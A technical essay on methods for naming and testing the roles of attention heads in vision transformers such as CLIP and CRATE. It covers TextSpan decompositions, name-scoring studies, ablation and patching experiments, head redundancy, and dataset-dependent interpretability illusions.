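An attention map doesn't show what a head adds to [CLS], so researchers have to examine the head's output, a vector of several hundred numbers with no obvious meaning. CLIP makes this output easier to interpret because its image and caption encoders are trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. As a result, directions in the shared space correspond roughly to words. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to describe heads by what they add to [CLS] instead of where they attend.

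### The image as a sum

CLIP's vector for an image is the final [CLS] state multiplied by a learned matrix P. Every layer only adds to [CLS], so the vector splits into separate terms:

$$M(I) = P z_{\text{CLS}}^{0} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_l P m_l, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\, a_i^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h} v_i^{l,h}$$

Here z⁰ is the starting state of [CLS], and m_l is what the MLP of layer l adds to it. The term c is token i's contribution to the output of head h in layer l, after P is applied. A Large CLIP model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so an image with 256 patches plus [CLS] has 98,688 such terms. Summing them over the tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of one patch.

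A final layer normalisation complicates this, because it rescales the whole sum by an amount that depends on the sum itself. Gandelsman and colleagues take that amount from the model's run on the image and treat it as fixed.

Each term lies in the same space as the captions, so its dot product with the vector for "An image of legs" measures how far one head, drawing on one patch, moves the image towards that text. A heatmap of these products over the picture is more informative than one of attention weights, because the products include the values. For a head that seems to recognise places, the patches that pushed one picture towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

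Such heatmaps, added together across all heads, also outlined objects better than raw attention did. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, they classified 75.2 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7 percent. The texts in this test named whole objects, so it doesn't measure how well the method would find legs.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing some of them with their averages and measuring how often CLIP still chose the right ImageNet class. Averaging the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered the Large model's accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Accuracy also fell little when they averaged the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four, and it was 74.4 percent when they averaged what [CLS] copies from itself. This last result partly answers the worry that [CLS] might be the main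 source of a head's output, though only for CLIP.

### TextSpan, step by step

TextSpan is the algorithm that turns a head's outputs into a list of texts. It starts with the head's contributions to many images and a pool of candidate texts, each encoded by CLIP. It reduces every text vector to the part that lies in the space the head can write to, then repeats three steps:

1. For each text, compute the dot product with the head's output on every image, and find how much this number varies across images.
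2. Add the text with the largest variance to the list.
3. Remove that text's direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining texts.

Variance is the criterion because we could learn nothing about an image from a head that added the same vector to every image. The removal step keeps the list from filling with synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs on four horse pictures, after subtracting their average, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool has three texts with made-up directions.

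| Text | Direction | Variance, round 1 | Direction after removing "brown" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brown" | (1, 0) | 9.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "tan" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "legs" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

TextSpan picks "brown" first and "legs" second. A plain ranking by variance would have put "tan" second, mostly because its meaning overlaps with that of "brown". In this example, "brown" accounts for 90 percent of the variance and "legs" for 10 percent. The lists that Gandelsman and colleagues publish don't include such percentages, so they don't show how much more one text accounts for than the next.

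They ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of the Large model. The table gives the first five texts, shortened, for some of these heads. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | First five texts | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangle, sphere | "Shapes" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 3, the number 10, the number fifteen | "Counting" |
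| Layer 22, head 11 | Charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop, black and white, red | "Colors" |
| Layer 22, head 3 | Legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf, a table | "Objects" |
| Layer 23, head 11 | The letter N, the letter J, serendipitous discovery, a fin, unusual angle | None given |

The label "Shapes" is convincing. "Counting" is less clear, since an image of the number 3 probably shows a printed numeral, and reading numerals is a different skill from counting people. Four of the five texts under "Colors" describe pictures with little colour.

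The list for the head named "Objects" starts with "An image of legs", the text along which the head's output varies most. Someone who read only that entry could have concluded that CLIP has a legs head, but the other four texts suggest that name is wrong. "Clothing" would fit three of the five, and "Objects" fits four if legs don't count as an object. Body parts are rare in these lists. In layers 20 to 22, no head has a majority of them among its first five texts.

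A head with "legs" at the top of its list may not respond to legs. CLIP learned its text vectors from captions, and pictures whose captions mention legs tend to contain trousers, shoes and whole people. The output of a head that responds to any of these could vary along the "legs" direction. The altered images that separate legs from their surroundings in attention maps would help here too, if we measured the dot product instead of the attention weight.

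TextSpan has a big advantage over inspecting maps because it applies the same procedure to every head, including the ones that make no sense. A reader can see, for example, that head 11 of layer 23 has a confusing list.

### What the texts in the pool decide

TextSpan can only choose texts that are in its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built a pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had found in the first results, such as colours and letters. A colour head can get five matching texts from a pool with dozens about colours, but if the pool has only two or three about legs, even a head whose output is only about legs will get a mixed list.

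To test how much the pool matters, they kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its chosen texts, replaced everything else with its average, and measured classification accuracy again. With 60 texts per head, the Large model scored 72.8 percent, close to its usual 75.3. For every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the 3,498 most common English words or the same number of random vectors. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes gave higher accuracy than the ChatGPT sentences with short lists, but about the same accuracy with 60 texts.

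The result for 60 texts is weaker evidence than it seems that the texts describe a head's output. Each head in this model works with 64 dimensions, so its outputs can vary in only about 64 independent directions, even though they are vectors of 768 numbers. Sixty texts that don't repeat one another span most of those directions regardless of their meaning. This would also explain why the choice between the two sets of sentences stopped mattering at 60. The advantage of real sentences in short lists, which names depend on, is better evidence that the texts describe the output.

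The decomposition also covers only direct effects, so if a head's information about legs reaches the image vector through a later MLP, TextSpan attributes none of it to the head. Confining the search to the last four layers makes sense for CLIP, but not necessarily for CRATE. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) took six models and replaced each layer's contribution with its average, one layer at a time, starting from the last. CLIP's accuracy fell to zero after a few layers, while the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced. CRATE also learned to classify ImageNet images, so its useful information may be spread over more layers.

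TextSpan produces lists of descriptions, and Gandelsman and colleagues read these and wrote names such as "Colors" or "Objects" themselves. They used such roles, assigned by hand, to choose which heads to switch off in a test with misleading backgrounds. They acknowledge that many heads have no clear role.

### Scoring the names

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured how well such names fit. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They named five heads by hand, and ChatGPT named the rest using those five as examples. Then they checked by hand how many of each head's texts matched its name. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three matching texts. Their entanglement score is how often, on average, heads share a name with other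 heads, and it is zero if none do.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) repeated the check on the same six models in *Pruning the Paradox*, with language models as judges. A text counted as a match only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all accepted it. The last column of the table adds up their figures for heads with three, four or five matching texts out of five.

| Model and patch size | Training data | Entanglement, 2024 | Three or more matches, judged by hand, 2024 | Three or more matches, judged by language models, 2025 |
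|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.750 |
| Base, 32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.626 |
| Base, 16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.792 |
| Base, 16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.771 |
| Large, 14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.657 |
| Large, 14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.844 |

By the 2024 count, most names failed in five of the six models. In the Base model trained on DataComp, only 7 of 48 heads had three texts that matched their name.

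The 2024 paper concludes that larger models are easier to interpret, but its numbers for OpenAI's models hardly support this. The share of well-named heads rises from 0.437 (21 of 48) to 0.453 (29 of 64), and one more success in the smaller model would have reversed the order. The paper also states that OpenAI's larger model is more entangled than its smaller ones, but its table shows the opposite, 0.359 compared with 0.437 and 0.500. For the models trained on LAION-2B, the share of well-named heads rises substantially, from 0.166 to 0.562. In the 2025 figures, that rise is smaller, from 0.771 to 0.844, and the large model ranks last among OpenAI's models.

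Lenient judges are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two sets of figures. Requiring three judges to agree should lower the score, and the judges' verdicts on 100 texts from three of the models agreed well with one author's, with a kappa above 0.8. The gap may instead come from a change in the names. In 2025, heads named "Descriptive", "Descriptions" and "Visual" all got five matches out of five, and almost any sentence about a picture matches "Visual". Vague names match more texts, so a head can score higher when its name becomes less informative.

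The "Objects" head with legs in its list also scored five out of five. ChatGPT named a head in one of the Base models "Body parts", but at most one of its five texts matched that name. The texts were "A leg", a colourful procession, a black-and-white portrait, wings in motion and a reading nook, and the name apparently came from the first.

The lists aren't fully stable either. For head 6 of layer 21 in the Large LAION-2B model, Gandelsman and colleagues and Madasu and colleagues report the same first four texts, but the fifth is "Serene countryside sunrise" in the 2023 paper and "A leg" in the 2025 paper. Neither has much to do with the rest of the list, which includes pizzerias and a motor race. A difference in the images or the pool could be enough to replace one with the other.

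Entanglement also depends on how broad the names are. Heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 in the same model both have lists of colours, but one has yellow, orange, green and pink, and the other has mostly greys and sepia. They count as entangled if both are called "Colors", but as distinct if they are called "bright colours" and "muted tones".

### Models that never learned captions

CRATE has no text encoder, so TextSpan can't be run on it directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a way around this for other vision transformers, including DINO, DINOv2 and DeiT, a standard transformer trained with class labels. They split a model's final vector into contributions from its components, mainly heads and MLPs, and train a linear map from each contribution to CLIP's space. Training adjusts the maps so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

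$$\text{loss} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - \mathbf{1} \rVert$$

Here f_i is the map for component i and **1** is the identity matrix. The second part keeps each map close to a pure rotation, because a map that stretched some directions could make a minor feature of a head look like its main one.

DeiT allows a check on the translation because it has its own vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on each component twice, once with these class vectors and once with the class names in CLIP's space after mapping. On average, the two runs shared 18.5 percent of their top ten classes. The overlap was 15.5 percent without the rotation constraint and 8 percent with one shared map for all components. Two random lists of ten would share about 1 percent, so the maps preserve some information,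 but more than four in five entries changed. Some of the replacements were close in meaning but didn't count as matches.

To test whether the output of head 0 in CRATE carries information about something specific, such as legs, a researcher may not need to search through thousands of texts. They could collect the head's outputs on photographs of animals with their legs in view and on others where the legs are cropped or hidden, then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart on new images. They should repeat the test on the other heads and on an untrained copy. If the classifier is right 85 percent of the time from head 0 and 84 percent from the head named "Face", both outputs carry information about legs, so the result doesn't justify naming head 0 after them.

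### Is a head the right thing to name?

The list for head 11 of layer 23, which includes letters and a fin, could mean several things, and a list of texts can't show which is right. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads have no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right text, or that some heads make sense only together with others. The head could also be polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs, such as reading letters and recognising fish.

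Heads that make sense only together are a serious problem for any method that names them one at a time. Suppose the directions for legs and brown are at right angles, and let L and B be signals that are independently +1 or −1 in each image. In (legs, brown) coordinates, head A writes (L, 2B) and head B writes (L, −2B). TextSpan would list "brown" first for both, since the variance is 4 along brown and 1 along legs. But their sum is (2L, 0), so the pair contributes information only about legs, even though neither head would be named "Legs".

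Balasubramanian and colleagues found no simple match between components and features. One component could encode several features, and a feature often needed several components. They therefore score each pair of component and feature instead of naming each component. A handful of example texts defines each feature, and the score is the correlation between the component's contribution along those texts and the whole model's. In their examples, "legs" is one of seven texts for "person", along with "face" and "arms", so the scores can't separate legs from people. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) also rank heads by concept, in models that generate text.

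Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for smaller units inside the head. They split the matrix that combines a head's value and output steps into pairs of directions. The head reads along one direction of each pair and writes along the other, and a number called the singular value measures the strength of the connection. Each head of the Large CLIP model has 64 pairs. They then search ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday concepts, for a few entries that describe each writing direction.

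This analysis needs no head outputs, so it doesn't depend on which images someone runs through the model. It does use an average image vector, computed from a large photo collection, to line up images with texts. Its results agree well with TextSpan's where the two can be compared. For head 7 of layer 22, TextSpan lists winter, spring, autumn and summer scenes, and Gentile and colleagues describe the head's strongest direction with winter clothes and bare trees. For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan lists pairs, trios and larger groups, and the strongest direction yields two girls, two combatants and comedy duos. Gentile and colleagues chose these examples, but two methods with different pools and inputs would rarely agree by luck, so their agreement supports a name better than any single list does.

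Their evidence that the descriptions are coherent is less independent. A language model rated how well the concepts for each direction fit together, but the search is already weighted toward concepts that resemble those it has chosen. More reassuringly, they could replace the last layer's directions with versions rebuilt from the concepts and lose almost no accuracy. The weights also can't show how often images activate a direction. A head might have a direction for legs that hardly any image activates.

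Singular vectors have to be at right angles to one another, and a model's features need not be. A sparse autoencoder drops this requirement. It is a small network trained to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions d_j from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad \text{with } f_j \ge 0 \text{ and most } f_j = 0$$

If a head recognises both letters and fish, the autoencoder can give each job its own direction, which a researcher can then name separately. It can also be trained on the output of a whole attention layer, so a feature split between two heads could appear as one direction. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) credits Kissane and colleagues with applying the method to attention-layer outputs in 2024, and cites their results as support for the view that single heads have independent representations,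 which would favour naming heads.

Learned directions have problems too. Gentile and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different sets of directions. They also describe absorption, in which a feature that seems to have one clear meaning fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A direction for legs might respond to dogs and tables but not to horses, because another direction already represents horses, including their legs. A researcher who named the direction "legs" from the images that activate it most strongly would have no reason to suspect that it misses horses.

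## Does the model use the head for the part it is named after?

Even if a head's output carries information about legs, the model may not use it, so researchers have to change the output and see how the model's answers change.

### Removing or replacing a head's output

The simplest change is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. This removes everything the head adds, including any part that is the same for every image. Suppose a head adds (5, 1) to [CLS] when legs are in view and (5, −1) when they aren't. The 5 carries no information about the image, but the later layers were trained with it present and may not work properly without it. Accuracy could then drop sharply for reasons unrelated to legs.

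Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many images. If half of the images show legs, the average is (5, 0), which keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies. But if all of the images show legs, the average is (5, 1), which is already the head's output for a photograph of a horse, so the replacement changes nothing.

Activation patching copies the head's output from one run of the model into another. For "Legs", a researcher could run the model on a photograph of a horse and on an edited copy with the legs painted out. They would then run the edited copy again, but with the head's output from the original photograph. If y is the model's score for "horse", the share of the lost score that the head restores is

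$$R = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{edited}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{edited}}}$$

If the scores are 6 for the original, 2 for the edited copy and 5 after patching, R is 0.75. The two pictures differ only in the legs, so patching can test for legs in particular. A second pair that differs only in the ears should give an R near 0 for the same head.

### Testing the name as well as the head

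If the "Legs" head in CRATE is named correctly, ablating it should harm tasks that depend on legs more than other tasks, and ablating other heads shouldn't produce the same pattern. A drop in overall accuracy wouldn't confirm the name, because the same drop could occur if the head supplied information about fur or the animal's outline.

A leg task could be telling lizards from snakes, and an ear task could be telling rabbits from guinea pigs. We choose photographs so that the intact model gets 80 percent right on each task. The results below are invented.

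| | Leg task | Ear task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 80 |
| Without the "Legs" head | 68 | 79 |
| Without a comparison head | 78 | 78 |

Without the "Legs" head, the model loses 12 points on the leg task and 1 on the ear task, a difference of 11. Without the comparison head, it loses 2 points on each, a difference of 0. If D is the drop in accuracy, h the named head and c the comparison head, the specific effect is

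$$S = (D_{\text{leg},h} - D_{\text{ear},h}) - (D_{\text{leg},c} - D_{\text{ear},c}) = (12 - 1) - (2 - 2) = 11$$

We need the comparison head because one task may be more sensitive to ablation than the other. If ablating the comparison head had lowered the leg task to 70 and the ear task to 79, the specific effect would be only 11 − 9 = 2 points.

An effect of 11 points could also be due to chance if there are few photographs. With 100 photographs per task, the standard error of S is about 8.5 points if we treat the four accuracies as independent. With 1,000, it is about 2.7 points, and an 11-point effect would be hard to explain by chance.

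A single comparison head might be unusual, so using all 11 other heads in the layer would be better. Even then, a head picked at random would have the largest specific effect in the layer one time in 12, so the researcher would also want to compare heads from neighbouring layers.

### Predicting an effect from a name

Gandelsman and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, with names for backgrounds instead of body parts. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land. Models tend to mistake a landbird on water for a waterbird, and a waterbird on land for a landbird, because they rely on the background.

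The researchers mean-ablated the direct effects of every head they had labeled by hand, from its TextSpan list, as "geolocation" or "image-location", though an appendix caption says they zeroed these effects. The experiment is a real test of the names because they chose the heads by their descriptions, not by their effect on Waterbirds.

In the Large model, accuracy in the worst group rose from 48 to 73 percent. This is the usual summary, but the results for all four groups are more informative.

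| Bird | Background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Waterbird | Land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird | Land | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| Waterbird | Water | 93.1 | 92.1 |

Accuracy rose by 25.2 and 11.6 points where the background was misleading, and hardly changed where the background matched the bird. We would expect this difference if the heads supply information about the background, and a general change in the model's accuracy wouldn't explain it.

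As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result, 57.7 percent. So random ablation can account for up to 10 of the 25 points, though taking the best of five tries makes the control harder to beat. The advantage over the control was smaller in the other two models. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6 to 57.5 percent in the Base model, compared with 52.3 for the best random set, and from 37.2 to 43.3 in the Huge model, compared with 37.0. Both models also got worse at recognising waterbirds on water, by 5.6 and 7.5 points, presumably because the background had been helping them.

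The experiment supports the names of the heads as a group, but it doesn't show that each head is named correctly, since one or two could be responsible for most of the improvement.

Basile and colleagues used a similar approach to control which words a model produces. To find heads for a concept, they started with a list of words, such as the names of countries, and measured how much of the variation in each head's output they could reconstruct from the directions the model associates with those words. They then flipped the sign of the highest-scoring heads' output.

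In Mistral-7B, a language model, researchers flipped eight heads picked out for countries, 0.8 percent of the total, and had the model answer trivia questions. Its performance fell noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and more gradually on the rest. Flipping ten different random sets of heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Flipping heads that a simpler method, the Logit Lens, had picked out for countries did equal harm to both kinds of question. Including the other questions therefore showed that these heads mattered to the model but were not specific to countries.

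They then tested LLaVA-NeXT, which writes captions for photographs. Flipping 16 heads that scored highly for colour removed almost all colour words from the captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. In one caption, a dachshund's pink sweater became just a sweater. Multiplying the output of 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. The method worked about as well for words about feelings and quantities.

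These heads are in the part of LLaVA-NeXT that generates text, not in its vision encoder. A "colour" head there might help the model choose colour words without helping it recognise colours. Flipping the sign of a head's output, or multiplying it by five, is a stronger intervention than ablation. If a head adds the vector h, ablation changes the sum by −h, flipping changes it by −2h, and multiplying by five changes it by +4h. The experiments show that a few heads can control colour words, but they don't measure how much the unedited model depends on those heads.

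### Effects that leave the name open

Researchers can also start from the effects and look for the heads behind them, as Wang, Hu and Jiang did in *V-SEAM* (2025). They tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that answer questions about pictures, on 12,647 questions covering attributes, objects and relations. They edited one feature of an image, such as the colour of an object, and kept only the cases where the model's answer changed from right to wrong. Then they copied activations from the run on the original image into the run on the edited one to find which layers restored the right answer. Most of this patching was done on whole layers.

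For single heads, they used a method that took less compute: they replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They called heads "positive" if replacing them lowered this probability the most where the model had been right, and "negative" if replacing them raised it the most where the model had been wrong.

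Removing the ten most positive heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7 to 82.3 percent, and removing the ten most negative raised it to 88.5. Removing ten random heads left it at 84.6. InstructBLIP's accuracy on questions about relations dropped the most, from 88.6 to 77.8 percent.

Wang and colleagues chose the heads using the same questions as in their main tests, which inflates the effects. When they chose heads using a random tenth of the questions and rescaled those heads instead of removing them, LLaVA gained 2.7 points, compared with 5.5 when they chose heads using all the questions. So the effect is probably real but smaller than in the main tests.

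Replacing the head's output with an average over other heads is also an odd choice. Each head's output passes through its own part of the output matrix, so the fifth number in one head's output doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another's. The average may therefore be very different from anything the head normally produces.

The main gap for naming is that the results give only one figure for each type of question. The positive heads for attributes were mostly different from those for objects, which suggests some specialisation. But to call the first group "attribute heads", we would need to know that removing them does little harm to the model's answers about objects.

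Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, started with heads named by eye, as Yu and colleagues did. The images were artificial spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Each contained a chirp, a tone that rises or falls, and the model had to predict the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The images also had titles, axis labels and colour bars, which were irrelevant to the task.

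Bahador used the attention maps to identify a head in the first layer as a text detector and another as a colour-bar detector. Other early heads seemed to pick out particular edges and corners of the plot. Some heads in layer 4 and layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp.

Bahador then set the weights of one head at a time to zero. The error rose by an average of 0.11 percent of its original value for heads in the first three layers and 0.34 percent for heads in layer 6. Bahador calls the second increase threefold higher and concludes that the deeper heads matter more to the task. But even with one layer 6 head removed, the model works almost as well as before.

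The increases in layer 6 had a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points. If that is the spread across the layer's 12 heads, ablating a head that attended only to the chirp did about as much harm as ablating one that Bahador hadn't singled out. Readers could then learn little from the attention maps about which heads in the layer the model needs.

There was also only one task, so the results couldn't support one name for a head over other possible names. Ablating the text detector had a small effect on the error, which fits its name because reading the title doesn't help to locate a chirp, but would also fit any other role irrelevant to the task. A better test would be to train a second output to read the axis labels and see whether ablating the text detector harms that output more than the chirp predictions.

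### When ablation has no effect

A small effect like Bahador's doesn't prove a name wrong, because other heads may supply the same information. Suppose the model recognises a lizard if its evidence for legs is at least 2, and two heads each contribute 3. Removing either head leaves 3, so the model still recognises the lizard, but removing both leaves 0 and it fails. Testing the heads one at a time would make both seem useless, even though the model needs at least one of them.

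Two pruning studies from 2019 showed how common this redundancy is in language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set one head at a time to zero in an English-to-French translation model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only eight of the 96 heads in one part of the model, and four of those removals improved the score. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a starting score of 36.05.

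But when the researchers removed more and more heads together, starting with those that seemed least important, performance fell sharply once about 20 percent of the heads were gone in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT. Some reviews give much higher figures. Kadem and Zheng, for instance, say the same paper showed that BERT can lose 70 to 90 percent of its heads with little effect on performance.

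Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked whether the heads that survive pruning are the ones with recognisable roles. Before pruning, they assigned a head to a grammatical relation only if it beat a baseline that always chose the most common relative position for that relation. In one model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the baseline. For linking nouns to adjectives, the figures were 74 and 72 percent, so position could explain almost all of the head's accuracy.

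They then gave each head a gate that could switch it off, and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. In a model that translated English into Russian, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and lose only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with positional and grammatical roles tended to be removed last. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads in every role the researchers had identified.

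This is good evidence that the roles matter for translation, but the original model may still have used the other 38 heads. The encoder kept learning during pruning, so the surviving heads could take over work from those that the gates switched off. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed to stop the work from moving there. They also found that several heads could serve the same grammatical relation, so ablating one of them might do little harm.

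Later work has tried to explain why redundancy and specialisation occur together. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the input has a known number of hidden features. With H heads and F features, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. The number of features in real images is unknown, so we can't work out in advance how many of CRATE's heads could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Nam and colleagues, who trained gates to find which heads help and which interfere. They found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads, so a list of single-head effects may not explain the model as a whole.

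Ablating a head can also lead later heads to contribute more in response to the missing information, so the final answer may hardly change. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only after an ablation. These can make the model seem to have had two heads for a job that it normally does with one.

To check whether other heads are redundant with the "Legs" head, a researcher could ablate heads in pairs. This is manageable within a layer of 12 heads, which has 66 pairs, but there are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads. To check for compensation, they could ablate the "Legs" head while holding the outputs of all later layers at their values from the intact model. If accuracy falls with those outputs held fixed but not after ordinary ablation, later layers were making up for the loss.

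### When an effect has another cause

A large effect can also mislead, because ablation may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the model may then fail because the input to its later layers is strange. Zero ablation is the most likely to cause this, but the average used in mean ablation can also be unnatural. If a head always writes either 3 or −3, its average is 0, a value it never produces. Copying the head's output from another random image avoids that problem, although the copied output may not fit the rest of the current image. An effect that appears with all of these methods is more convincing than one that appears only with zero ablation.

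The head may also be polysemantic. Suppose it supplies information about both legs and grass, and most of the lizards in the leg task are on grass. Ablating it will lower accuracy on the leg task even if the model uses only the information about grass. In a real case, Basile and colleagues found that flipping heads they had chosen for handwritten digits or house numbers also harmed the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. "Handwritten digits" would have been too narrow a name for those heads.

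Even our specific effect of 11 points might come from a head that provides the outline of the whole animal. The outline helps a lot in telling a lizard from a snake and less in telling a rabbit from a guinea pig. To test this, we would need another task that depends on outlines but not on legs, such as telling eels from flatfish. If ablating the "Legs" head harmed that task too, "outline" would be the better name.

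### A better-supported role: induction heads

The role of induction heads in language models is much better established than that of any head named after a body part. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If a story has mentioned "Mr Quill" and the latest word is "Mr", the head attends to "Quill" and raises its probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the role by this behaviour, so other researchers can check whether a head has it without judging attention maps by eye.

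The check uses random tokens. We take a block of n random tokens, repeat it, and calculate how much weight the head places on the correct earlier token throughout the second copy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} a_{t,\,t-n+1}$$

With n = 50, a head that spread its weight evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so the head can't use either to find the right token. It could still use position, because the right token is always 49 places back, but varying the length of the blocks removes that cue.

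According to Kadem and Zheng, removing induction heads impairs a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, while other abilities remain. The causal evidence is strongest for small attention-only models. For larger models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* relies more on correlations.

One of these correlations is that induction heads form during the same short period, early in training, when language models rapidly get better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Models with a single layer, which normally can't form such heads, don't show the same sudden improvement. The shared timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement, but a large delay between the two would have been a serious problem for the theory.

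CRATE's "Legs" head has none of this support.

| Evidence | Induction heads | CRATE's "Legs" head |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, plus a higher probability for that token | One word, with no threshold and no statement of which legs count |
| Score | Weight on the correct token in repeated random sequences | None for legs |
| Ablation | Selective loss of learning from the prompt | None |
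| Timing | Heads form as models suddenly get better at using earlier text | No measurements during training |

A researcher could supply the definition, the ablation and the timing with ordinary effort. For the timing, they would save copies of CRATE throughout training and measure the head's selectivity for legs and the model's accuracy on the leg task in each copy. If the model could tell lizards from snakes long before any head favoured legs, something other than a leg head would have to explain its early success.

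The score is harder to reproduce in vision because images have no close equivalent to a sequence of random tokens. A meaningless text can still contain an exact repetition for the head to detect, but an image stripped of shape, texture and context no longer contains legs. The closest substitute would be a single score that combines results from altered pictures, such as upside-down animals and line drawings.

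## Does the role hold across datasets, training runs and training methods?

Suppose CRATE's "Legs" head passed every test so far: it attends preferentially to legs wherever they are in the picture, its output carries information about them, and ablating it harms the leg task more than other tasks. The result would still apply to only one trained model and one collection of photographs. Yu and colleagues claim that the division into parts emerges from CRATE's design. If so, part heads must appear again when someone retrains CRATE, and they should be rarer in models with a different design.

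### When the dataset changes the meaning

A unit in a network can seem to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* for the 768 numbers in BERT's final [CLS] vector, which they call neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values.

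The top sentences for neuron 221 depended on the dataset. In Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing name for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

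Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' top sets, compared with 14 percent of the random sets, so people weren't just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. So a consistent pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit of the network. A similar check would be easy for CRATE, where each head is a subspace. A researcher could replace head 0's subspace with a random one of the same size, draw the maps, and mix them with the real ones for the blind raters. If the raters name the random maps just as often, the name carries information about the tokens in that layer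 and very little about head 0.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the four collections occupy different regions of its space, and neighbours within a region tend to have similar meanings. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore often share a topic, which depends on the collection. Some meanings carried over between collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value within a single collection for 23 to 30 percent of the word and neuron pairs tested, and in all four collections for 1.9 percent.

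Attention maps compare patches within an image, while top sentences compare whole inputs with each other, so the illusion may be weaker or stronger for heads. But a narrow dataset can mislead in the same way. For example, a head that attended to whatever holds an object up would look like a "Legs" head on animal photographs, a "Wheels" head on cars and a "Trunks" head on trees.

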